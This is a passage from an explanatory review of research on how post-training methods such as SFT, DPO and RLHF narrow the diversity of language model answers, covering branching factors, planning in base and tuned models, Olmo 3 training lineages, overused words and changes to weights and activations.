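where N is the length of the answer and H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the whole sequence of tokens Y. The entropy of a single choice is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible tokens. It equals log 4 for four equally likely tokens, which gives a branching factor of 4. If one token has a probability of 95.5% and another has 4.5%, the branching factor is only about 1.2. The measure thus resembles perplexity, but it concerns the text that the model itself would write.

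Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from base and tuned models on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Tuning typically lowered the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. Over the first five tokens, the base model would then have

$$12^5 = 248{,}832$$

effective paths, and the tuned model

$$1.2^5 \approx 2.5$$

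A tenfold difference at each token compounds to a 100,000-fold difference after five tokens. Small shifts in token choices add up to a new layout in the same way. Both figures are effective numbers, so the tuned model can still write other openings, but it rarely does. Because a finite set of samples misses rare continuations, Yang and colleagues treat their absolute values as lower bounds and trust the ratios between models more. Part of the drop comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference tuning.

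When a model has few likely continuations, the sampling method affects its output less. Researchers gave Llama models science and technology questions from MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, and varied the randomness of sampling. The table compares a cautious setting, which favours likely tokens and excludes the least likely ones, with sampling from the full distribution.

| Model | Correct, cautious sampling | Correct, full sampling |
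|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% |

With cautious sampling, the large base model did about as well as the tuned one. It could evidently answer most of these questions well but did so less reliably when sampling became more random, which is consistent with the argument about noise. In the smaller model, a nine-point gap remains even under cautious sampling, so unlucky tokens cannot explain all of the difference.

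The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random tokens, which gives the model no task to plan for. To test the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued. They conclude that any language model tends to become more predictable as it builds on its own text, while tuning determines how low the branching factor is and how quickly it falls. Some of the tuned models' self-prediction is therefore common to language models in general, but this doesn't explain the gap between tuned and base models.

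More natural interruptions have a similar effect. In one test, a model had a plan for a chess endgame and then received a message that its intended checks now risked a stalemate. Messages like this, which upset the plan, raised the branching factor compared with messages that everything was going well. The rise was smallest in the most heavily tuned models, and sometimes close to zero. These models may be sticking to a fixed pattern, or they may be confident about how to respond to bad news. The branching factor can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the number of open continuations, not their content.

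Yang and colleagues also argue that models commit to a path. As evidence, they report that accuracy dropped when they cut off a reasoning model's answer after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled a new continuation. This result is hard to interpret, because a new continuation from the same model with the same settings has the same distribution as the original, so average accuracy should not change. The drop must come from a difference in how they selected the original answers or sampled the new ones.

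### A few words from a tuned model

The main evidence that the narrow paths already exist in base models comes from nudging, a procedure Yang and colleagues took from Fei, Razeghi and Singh. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model writes the answer, but whenever its most probable next token has a low probability, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model supplies a single word and the base model continues.

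Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and they lowered the base model's branching factor. It fell quickly on general requests to an assistant and more slowly, though still clearly, on exam questions. Yang and colleagues infer that tuning teaches a model to begin with words such as "Sure", which lead it onto predictable paths already learned in pretraining, and that it does not reshape generation from scratch. The helper was much smaller than the base model, so superior knowledge is unlikely to explain its effect.

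The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than this. The small tuned model could supply words wherever the base model's next word was uncertain, not just at the opening. An answer might turn into a list, change topic or end at these points, so the tuned model may have supplied much of the outline, one word at a time. Removing the base model's most uncertain choices would also tend to lower the branching factor, whatever words replaced them. A stricter test would give the base model a fixed opening and no further help.

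A low branching factor also doesn't show that the base model has followed the tuned model's path. Yang and colleagues give an example with two-token answers. In one model, the first token is equally likely to be a or b, and the second is equally likely to be c or d. In another, the first token is equally likely to be any of the four and determines the second. Both models have four equally likely answers and an average branching factor of 2, so the average doesn't show whether the first token determines the second.

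### Built by tuning or entered by default

The two papers describe much the same behaviour but interpret it differently. Li and colleagues think tuning has produced a plan, with anchor spans that keep a long answer on course. Yang and colleagues think the path was already available in the base model and tuning has made it the default. Both interpretations predict similar answers and a low branching factor, so these findings can't show which is right.

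Letting the base model continue from the opening of a tuned model's answer, and counting anchor spans in the results, could show whether tuning changes only how answers begin or also how they continue. Suppose a span from the middle of an answer appears in 60% of the tuned model's answers and 2% of the base model's when each is given only the question. If the base model's rate rises to 55% when it is also given the first 15 tokens of a tuned answer, it already tended to produce the span after such an opening. If the rate rises only to 5%, tuning must also affect what comes later in the answer.

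Neither paper reports such a count, but Lin and colleagues found that a base model disagrees less with a tuned model's answer as the answer goes on, which supports the view that the base model already contained the path. Yet the tokens on which the two models disagreed included "However" and "Remember", which often open a new part of an answer. The base model may be able to complete each part on its own, while tuning influences which part comes next. One could check this by comparing the base model's probability for the first token of each anchor span with its probabilities for the rest of the span. If only the first tokens had low probabilities, even late in the answer, that would mean tuning keeps choosing the next part.

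### Planning in base and tuned models

The word "blueprint" suggests that something in the network represents a later part of the answer and shapes the words before it, not just that the answer follows a familiar sequence of sentences. Hanna and Ameisen split this into two conditions that one can test by intervening in the network. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for it (backward planning).

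The standard example of a model planning ahead comes from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed it, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. But Haiku is a tuned model whose base version is not public, so the study could not show whether this ability came from pretraining or tuning.

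In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) compared 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both base and tuned versions. They calculated the average difference in a model's hidden state between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference at the end of a couplet's first line. In one case, the first line ended in "wing" and Google's Gemma 2 ended the second with "where true joy will sing". When they shifted the hidden state towards words like "light", the model wrote "bathed in a golden light", so the words before the rhyme changed too.

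Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. The model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, which means the rest of the line was leading up to it. Base models passed this test too, but larger models and tuned models generally scored higher. Maar and colleagues conclude that post-training may strengthen planning, and they cite the work on anchor spans in support. Tuned models also rhyme more reliably, which may explain part of their advantage, because a base model that doesn't treat the text as a rhyming couplet has no rhyme to plan for.

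A comparison on programming tasks supports the same conclusion. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on short Python exercises. They counted a model as planning if it represented a later token in advance and if suppressing this representation removed that token from the program and changed both the next token and some of the tokens in between. Of 60 exercises that the tuned model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised token by token, and left the rest unclassified. The base model solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

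The base model failed one problem that required the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Nainani and colleagues found internal representations of both the "2" in that formula and a minus sign from a wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. In this case, tuning had apparently removed a competing plan and left the right one in place. Another exercise asks for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits. The tuned model planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned to use the "max" function, and the researchers found no sign of the sorting plan in the base model.

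They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. The first exercise supports this better than the second, where the tuned model had a plan that the base model seems to have lacked. Their method may also be biased towards finding continuity between the two models, because the tool that separates a network's activity into individual concepts was trained only on the base model and could miss anything tuning added. They also chose only exercises that the tuned model solved, so the base model could not have done better.

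Planning also depends on model size, so only a comparison between models of the same size can show what tuning does. Hanna and Ameisen gave tuned Qwen 3 models sentences to complete, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the article has to fit the next word, "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an", and suppressing their representation of the profession made "an" less likely. In couplets, the same models often settled on a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line around it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes can predict a couplet's second rhyme word better from the line break than from the first word after it, and that in Gemma 3 this gap grows from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Like the other probe results, this does not show that the model uses the information.

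These experiments concern a rhyme at the end of a line or a token in a short program, whereas an answer's outline extends over hundreds of tokens. Testing for a blueprint by the same standard would require suppressing, near the start of an answer, the representation of an anchor span that comes late in it, then checking whether the sections before that span change. If they changed in the tuned model, but not in a base model that started from the same opening and reached the same span, tuning would have added a plan where the base model was only following a familiar sequence.

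## Which training stage narrows the answers

Llama-2-chat went through SFT before RLHF, so the shared outlines in its answers could come from the example answers, from human feedback, or from both. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Answers varied less after RLHF than after SFT, both between attempts at the same prompt and across different prompts.

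That made human feedback seem the likely cause, but later studies reached different conclusions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite some that attribute the loss of diversity to DPO in storytelling, to the reward step in creative tasks, and to SFT in reasoning. They asked whether the data used at each stage could explain the disagreement.

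### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3 suits this question because its developers released a copy of the model after every stage of three training routes, or lineages, that start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

- Think learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million worked answers from two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. DPO and RLVR follow.
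- Instruct answers directly. It starts from Think's SFT model, not from the base model, and goes through another round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including three GPT models. It then has its own DPO and RLVR stages.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and released six variants with different rewards.

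Hardly any of Olmo 3's preference data came from people, so the DPO results concern preference tuning on judgements made largely by models.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 models on 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested questions. They deleted any written-out reasoning and compared only the final answers. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers e, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and the diversity D is the average distance between two of the K answers:

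$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

D is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. On average, it fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
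| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. Instruct's SFT started from a model that had already lost 62 points of diversity and raised diversity by 24 points, leaving a net change of −38. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this gain to the wider range of sources, though they grant that retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own.

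They say DPO had a small effect in Think because there was nothing left to remove. This can only be part of the explanation, because DPO removed about a tenth of what remained in Think (4 of 38 points) but more than a third in Instruct (23 of 62). The two lineages also used different preference pairs, and nobody tried Instruct's pairs on Think's SFT model, so the study can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the pairs.

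The results also differ between tasks, which the averages don't show. Four of the 15 tasks are open-ended: general requests, story prompts, contested questions, and difficult requests from real users. On these, Instruct was 56 points below the base model after SFT, and DPO lowered it by only 9 more. So in the kind of conversation where people notice an assistant's habits, most of the narrowing came before preference tuning. DPO made its largest cuts, of 42 to 63 points, in news summaries, competition mathematics, predicting a program's output, and questions about common misconceptions.

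The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because on many tasks this training barely changed the model, and a model that has hardly changed will keep its variety. The RL-Zero variants solved 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, and a GPT judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. On general requests, however, three of the six variants lost about half of the base model's diversity. The rewards for mathematics, code and formatting also came from automatic checks, so the RL-Zero results are limited evidence about reinforcement learning on human preferences.

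Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip their reasoning, to test whether reasoning first made the answers alike. They report that diversity did not recover, and conclude that the narrowing lies in the weights. Their figures support this on most tasks. On all three summarisation tasks, however, the final Think model's diversity roughly doubled without the reasoning. The quality of the summaries also dropped sharply, so bad summaries probably account for much of the extra variety.

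The answers converged in meaning more than in wording. For stories, a measure of how many different word sequences appear rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while D fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Think writes more similar stories in more varied words, although a test for contradictions between them suggests that the plots still differ. If tuning affected only word choice, we would expect the answers to converge more in wording than in meaning. Most of each change had occurred by the end of SFT.

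### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

A model that makes fewer mistakes will also give less varied answers, but this loss is harmless. To separate it from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all 16 answers and over the correct ones alone. If tuning only removed errors, the correct answers would stay as varied as before.

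On grade-school mathematics, the diversity of all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, a loss of 0.121. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a loss of 0.085, so about 70% of the loss remains when the wrong answers are excluded. Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares for mathematics, 57% to 64%. They report 83% for obeying formal instructions, 38% for the Python exercises in MBPP, and under 10% for those in HumanEval. These shares are rough. For MBPP, their own figures for the final Think model give about 65%, not 38%, and the base model solved few HumanEval problems, which leaves few correct answers to compare. Still, tuning evidently both removes wrong answers and narrows the range of correct ones, in proportions that vary with the task.

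The narrowing among correct answers weakens a common method for improving accuracy, which is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. With 16 samples, this method raises the base model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 56% to 80%, but Think gains only 0.4 points because Think's 16 answers are nearly the same.

The 16 samples also show how often a model finds the correct answer at least once. On grade-school mathematics, pass@16 is between 94% and 97% for every model in the study, whereas a single attempt succeeds 93% of the time for Think and 56% for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the models differ in reliability and that the base model already had the knowledge. Results on other tasks are more mixed. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate for one attempt, then for 16.

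| Task | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition geometry | 21% / 50% | 43% / 63% | 51% / 60% |
| MBPP (Python) | 24% / 54% | 38% / 53% | 44% / 58% |
| HumanEval (Python) | 2% / 14% | 81% / 98% | 88% / 96% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 10% / 29% | 8% / 20% | 9% / 19% |

The base model catches up with Instruct on MBPP, so it can write working programs, yet it fails most of HumanEval even with 16 attempts. The tuned models may have an advantage on HumanEval because between 15% and 30% of its text also appears in the SFT and DPO data of the two lineages, compared with about 1% or less for MBPP. The base model may also have continued HumanEval's prompts in a form that the tests could not run. On questions about misconceptions, the base model does better than the tuned models, which tend to repeat the same mistake across their 16 attempts.

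### One long answer in place of several

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) had already argued in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss of variety is harmless. In their view, tuning removes poor answers and merges several good ones into a single longer answer.

One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, the same model with the URIAL prompt, and the chat version. Each answered 434 contested questions five times, and the study measured the share of distinct words that two answers to the same question had in common. The average was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 with URIAL and 0.36 for the chat model. Answers also got longer, from 37 words for the base model to 203 with URIAL and 412 for the chat model.

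GPT-4 then sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, so a user who samples it five times may get two opposing views in separate answers. The chat model usually presented both views in one answer. Lake and colleagues borrow the terms "distributional pluralism" for variety across answers and "Overton pluralism" for variety within one.

A test with 50 open-ended requests checked whether anything useful had disappeared. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. Base-model answers containing something the chat model had left out were usually unhelpful.

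The chat model's longer answers make this test easier for it to pass. They averaged 552 words on these requests, compared with 149 for the base model, so a chat answer has room for most of what a base-model answer contains. Merging is also impossible for some tasks, since five short stories can't be combined into one that preserves them all. Nor can merging explain the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues found among correct solutions to the same problem.

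Merging offers a simple explanation for some anchor spans. If every answer comparing Python and JavaScript covers all the usual differences, any two will share most of their points, whether or not the model has an outline for these answers.

Lake and colleagues also tried to reproduce the chat model's answers by prompting base models alone. When the prompt included example answers from the chat model and hints about what to say, the base model's answers resembled the chat model's as closely as the chat model's resembled one another. They take this as further support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the hints supplied some of the content, so the result is weak evidence of how readily the base model would choose those points on its own. The comparison also doesn't show whether SFT or RLHF did the filtering and merging.

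### One lesson taught by three methods

In the Olmo 3 study, both the method and the data change from stage to stage. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, varied the method while teaching the same preference. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable courses of action, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained the models to always favour the same end. They ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. Because each question had only two permitted answers, they could calculate the RLHF objective exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

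All three methods made the favoured side dominant, and SFT needed only a small fraction of one pass through the data. The effect carried over to topics left out of training and to answers in the model's own words, even though training used only multiple-choice questions. Imitating one-sided examples is therefore enough to narrow the answers, without preference tuning.

Dierking and colleagues can't tell which method narrows the answers most, because a training step in SFT has no exact counterpart in RLHF, and SFT has no setting that matches the weight of RLHF's KL penalty. Real preference data are also rarely as one-sided as theirs.

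The models also got worse at taking the other side when a prompt told them to. This fits poorly with the simplest reweighting view, in which training changes what a model says by default but a clear instruction should still bring out the rest. In DPO and RLHF, the models lost more of this ability as the researchers weakened the KL penalty. In most cases where the instruction failed, the model also could not identify which of the two actions matched the requested view. Less often, it understood the instruction but did not follow it. When Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned the models only to recognise which action matched which view, much of the lost ability came back and the new default mostly stayed. The original training had probably made the other perspective hard to reach without erasing it.

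### Overused words

Readers noticed early on that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that human feedback is a likely source. They gave the base and Instruct versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and compared the words in the continuations. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 125 in the Instruct version, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51. The base version used "nuanced" only once or twice in the whole sample, so the size of that increase is uncertain. But of 32 words that other researchers had listed as typical of chatbots, 28 were more frequent in the Instruct version.

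The Instruct version had been through SFT as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward think preference tuning is the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that the other steps have this effect. That is a rather weak reason, and their experiment with human raters is more informative. They had the Instruct model write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords. For 30 topics, they paired the version with the most of these words with the version with the fewest, at nearly equal length. They recruited 400 participants from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used, since AI companies often hire raters in such places. After they removed careless responses, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words.

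A preference this small can still matter, because the tuning objective amplifies slight majorities. But it doesn't explain "nuanced", the most overused word. Raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. If the raters who trained Llama felt the same, "nuanced" must have spread for some other reason.

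Mahapatra's May 2026 preprint, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, seems to contradict them. He writes in the abstract that distortions of style "do not worsen under RLHF". He counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 texts from each model. He divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large collection of human writing, then averaged the 24 ratios, so an average of 1 would match human writing. He tested four pairs of base and instruct models.

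| Model | Base | Instruct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average ratio rose in three of the four pairs, by factors of about 2.4 to 13. The claim that nothing worsened rests on the p-values, which were all above 0.25. A high p-value means that chance could have produced the difference, not that there was no difference. The test was also unlikely to detect a difference, because one or two features dominate each average. In the tuned OLMo, headings were about 2,100 times as common as in the human texts, and they account for 87 of the 104.6 points in the average. In the Llama 3.1 base model, "delve into" accounts for more than half of the average of 12.4.

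None of the pairs compares a model immediately before and after RLHF. Mahapatra says the two Llama pairs isolate its effect because their instruct versions had RLHF on top of instruction tuning, but each pair compares the base model with the finished one, so the difference includes the effects of both stages. Mahapatra's findings conflict with Juzek and Ward's much less than the two abstracts suggest. The average ratio nearly tripled in the 3-billion-parameter Llama pair, which Juzek and Ward also studied.

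Mahapatra's results show that base models depart from average human writing before any tuning. He attributes this partly to "context shift". People mostly ask models to explain things, and explanatory prose has more headings and lists than the average text in a large collection. Some of what readers recognise as chatbot style is therefore the style of explanatory writing, which the prompt alone can produce. A base model also used "delve into" frequently, so preference tuning is not needed to produce that phrase, though a base model trained on recent web text may have learned it from chatbot output.

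### The share that belongs to preference tuning

A rough estimate for one well-documented model, Olmo 3 Instruct, is that DPO accounts for about a third of the lost diversity (23 of 66 points). The share is about a seventh on the four open-ended tasks, and in Olmo 3 Think it is very small on every kind of task. Yang and colleagues likewise found that part of the fall in the branching factor comes from SFT. These shares depend on the order of the stages. SFT comes before DPO, and DPO might have removed much of the same variety if it had come first.

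SFT may do most of the narrowing in a modern pipeline while preference tuning still determines which structure the answers share. Diversity measures how much a model's answers differ from one another, so two models can score the same while writing in quite different ways. Suppose every answer after SFT consists of four plain paragraphs, and every answer after DPO has numbered points and a closing caveat. Diversity has not changed, but DPO has replaced one pattern with another. The two Tülu answers about RLHF differed in roughly this way.

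Human preferences can also reach a model through its SFT data. The GPT models that wrote many of Instruct's examples had gone through preference tuning, so a model that imitates them can pick up habits that raters rewarded, even if it never trains on comparisons. Contractors wrote InstructGPT's SFT examples, so that data didn't come from preference-tuned models. This may be one reason early studies attributed the narrowing to RLHF, while the Olmo 3 study attributes more of it to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues can identify the stage at which Olmo 3's answers became alike, but not whose preferences shaped the answers it learned to imitate.

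## What changes inside the network

A shared outline looks the same whether training created it or only made an existing habit the default. With open models, researchers can also compare the networks before and after tuning. One method compares every weight, which shows where training changed the network and by how much. The other gives both models the same text and compares their activations, the numbers they compute while reading it. Activations show what a network represents, and researchers can alter them to find out what the network uses them for.

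If a tuned model uses the base model's representations, that favours the reweighting view, whereas representations that exist only in the tuned model favour the pattern-building view.

### How many weights move

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference tuning. It counts a weight as unchanged if its two values differ by no more than 0.00001.

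| Training step | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| DPO, Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 81.4% |
| DPO, Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 95.2% |
| PPO, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for mathematics | 80.8% |
| RLVR applied directly to a base model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| SFT, three models | 6% to 15% |

The paper's main results for reinforcement learning and preference tuning range from 68.5% to 96.0%, though an appendix adds one model at 53%. The changed weights are spread over all layers in similar proportions, and the update isn't confined to a few directions. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can move its output, and the matrices of changes in the smaller Tülu model averaged 99.8% of the highest possible rank.

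The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on the threshold used. With a threshold of 0.00000001, the figure for the PPO model falls from 80.8% to 52.5%. The models also store their weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can therefore take only values about 0.0001 apart, so a smaller change disappears in rounding and the weight counts as unchanged.

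Preference tuning tends to change fewer weights than SFT, which Mukherjee and colleagues attribute to the training text. When the answers in the preference pairs were unlike the model's own, DPO left only about 7% of the weights unchanged. SFT on answers that a model had written itself left 91% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and a related safeguard had almost no effect on the share of unchanged weights (68.8% instead of 69.8%). A sparse update is therefore mainly evidence that the model already tended to write that kind of text. This fits the reweighting view, but in an ordinary pipeline the model has just learned to write that way from SFT, which changes nearly every weight.

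To test whether updating only the changed weights was enough, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run from the same starting point with the same data, but blocked updates to weights that had stayed the same in the first run. The two final models agreed on 94.0% of their weights, and the restricted one averaged slightly higher across five tests, at 41.9 against 40.3. A reinforcement learning run on mathematics gave a similar result. Much of the agreement is automatic, since the blocked weights had hardly moved in the first run and could not move in the second. The test scores are better evidence that updates to the other weights were not needed.

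Finding these weights requires a full training run, but their location depends partly on the starting model. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

### Why a small update can do a lot

The 19% of weights that changed in the smaller Tülu model come to about 1.5 billion numbers, so a sparse update can still be far longer than the short programs that bring out assistant behaviour. Even a tiny change to each weight can matter, because a network adds up thousands of them at a time. A unit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes in 4,096 inputs x_i, multiplies each by a weight w_i and adds the results. If training changes the weights by δ_i, the sum changes by

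$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} \delta_i\, x_i$$

Suppose that every input is either 1 or −1 and that every weight changes by 0.0001. If the signs of the changes are random, the effects mostly cancel, and Δ is typically about 0.006. If each change has the same sign as its input, Δ is 0.41. Training tends to produce this second pattern because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. Even if only a fifth of the weights change this way, Δ is 0.08, about 13 times its typical size when all of them change randomly.

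Later layers then compute with the shifted values. A shift of 0.41 in one token's final score changes a 50-50 choice between two tokens to 60-40, and an outline depends on many such choices.

Reordering the units in a layer and moving their connections with them changes almost every weight in the layer's matrices, but the network still computes exactly what it did before. Counting changed weights therefore can't show whether RLHF builds new patterns or only reweights existing ones.

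### One update, split in two

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, went further and tested what different parts of an update do. They froze the original weights and trained adapters. The adapter for each weight matrix is itself a matrix ΔW, which they broke down by singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

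$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

Each part responds to one pattern v_i in the input and adds one pattern u_i to the output with strength σ_i. Zhang and colleagues call the 16 strongest parts the "head" and the rest the "tail". They could add either one to the base model without the other.

In 12 combinations of model, training method and data, a few parts grew much stronger than the rest during training, while the weaker ones remained. The concentration was mild in the run that was followed most closely, where the effective rank, a measure of how many parts the strength is spread across, fell only from 43.6 to 42.0 out of a possible 64.

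To find out what the head and the tail do, they trained two adapters with DPO on artificial tasks with checkable answers. One run favoured tasks with short, direct solutions, and the other favoured tasks with several steps. The table gives the share of correct answers for each part.

| Added to the base model | Direct run, familiar tasks | Direct run, trick tasks | Multi-step run, familiar tasks | Multi-step run, unfamiliar tasks |
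|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.1% | 32.9% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| Whole adapter | 22.6% | 50.6% | 21.0% | 1.3% |
| Head only | 0.7% | 21.2% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Tail only | 15.7% | 31.9% | 15.9% | 8.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head carries the main effect on behaviour, because it had a large effect on its own, while the tail had almost none. But the whole adapter behaves differently from the head alone. In the direct run, the head alone nearly wiped out the model's success on familiar tasks, and adding the tail raised it above the base model's level. Across all six tests in that run, the whole adapter's scores differed from the head's by 20 points on average, and from the untuned model's by only 10. In the multi-step run, the average differences were 12 and 11 points.

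Zhang and colleagues then combined the head from one run with the tail from the other. The mixtures behaved almost like the head alone, differing from it by about 3 points on average. The researchers take this as evidence that the head determines the character of a run. The result also shows that a tail works only with the head it was trained with, so a part of the update that has no visible effect by itself can determine whether another part helps or harms.

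Restricting the training itself gave similar results. With only the head kept after every training step, the direct run reached 16% on familiar tasks, compared with 28% for unrestricted training and 14% for the base model. Keeping only the tail left the scores unchanged.

They think people debating whether tuning reweights old capabilities or creates new patterns overlook how the update is organised. Their experiments do not settle that debate, because sorting the parts of an update by strength doesn't show whether any of them adds something the base model lacked. The evidence also comes from adapters and artificial tasks, and updates from full RLHF may be organised differently.

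### A detour around old machinery

An early study of activations found that preference tuning can change a behaviour while leaving its source in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small base model from OpenAI, write less toxic text. They looked at the units called neurons, which make up a large part of each layer. If x is the hidden state, the neurons add

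$$\sum_{i=1}^{4096} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

to it. Here k_i determines when neuron i becomes active, v_i is what the neuron then writes into the hidden state, and f turns the match between x and k_i into a strength. Each v_i makes some tokens more likely and others less so.

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose v_i pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these neurons promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one such v_i from the hidden state lowered an automatic toxicity score for the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors contribute to toxic output.

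DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic vectors or any other weights. The toxic neurons became less active because small changes in the earlier layers added an offset to the hidden state, so that it matched their k_i less closely. Much of this offset came from inactive neurons. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron outputs a slightly negative number instead of zero. Small changes to the v_i of thousands of inactive neurons can therefore add up to a noticeable shift, which makes the size of a weight change a poor guide to its effect.

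The result favours reweighting, since the old behaviour became rarer while the mechanism behind it remained. It would also help explain why researchers have often found safety tuning easy to reverse. But the experiment's design made a small detour around that mechanism likely. The preferred texts were GPT-2's own continuations, which, given later findings by Mukherjee and colleagues, should require little change to the model. Lee and colleagues had also generated the toxic texts by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they used to find the toxic neurons, so the training signal pointed along the direction they later studied. Learning to avoid certain words is also simpler than learning to organise an answer.

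### What carries over from the base model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence in base and tuned models. Its main models were three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (the base model, Meta's Instruct version and the Tülu 3 SFT model) and a similar set from Mistral.

To locate knowledge in the models, the researchers had them judge pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While a model read the false statement, they replaced its hidden state at one layer and one token with the hidden state from the true statement. If this shifted the verdict towards "true", that layer and token carried the knowledge. The resulting maps for the base and Instruct models were almost the same, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of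 statements.

Du and colleagues also moved hidden states between the base and tuned models. The tuned models could nearly always use the base models' hidden states, but the base models often could not use the tuned models' hidden states. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts working and added some that the base models could not use. These added representations are evidence for the pattern-building view.

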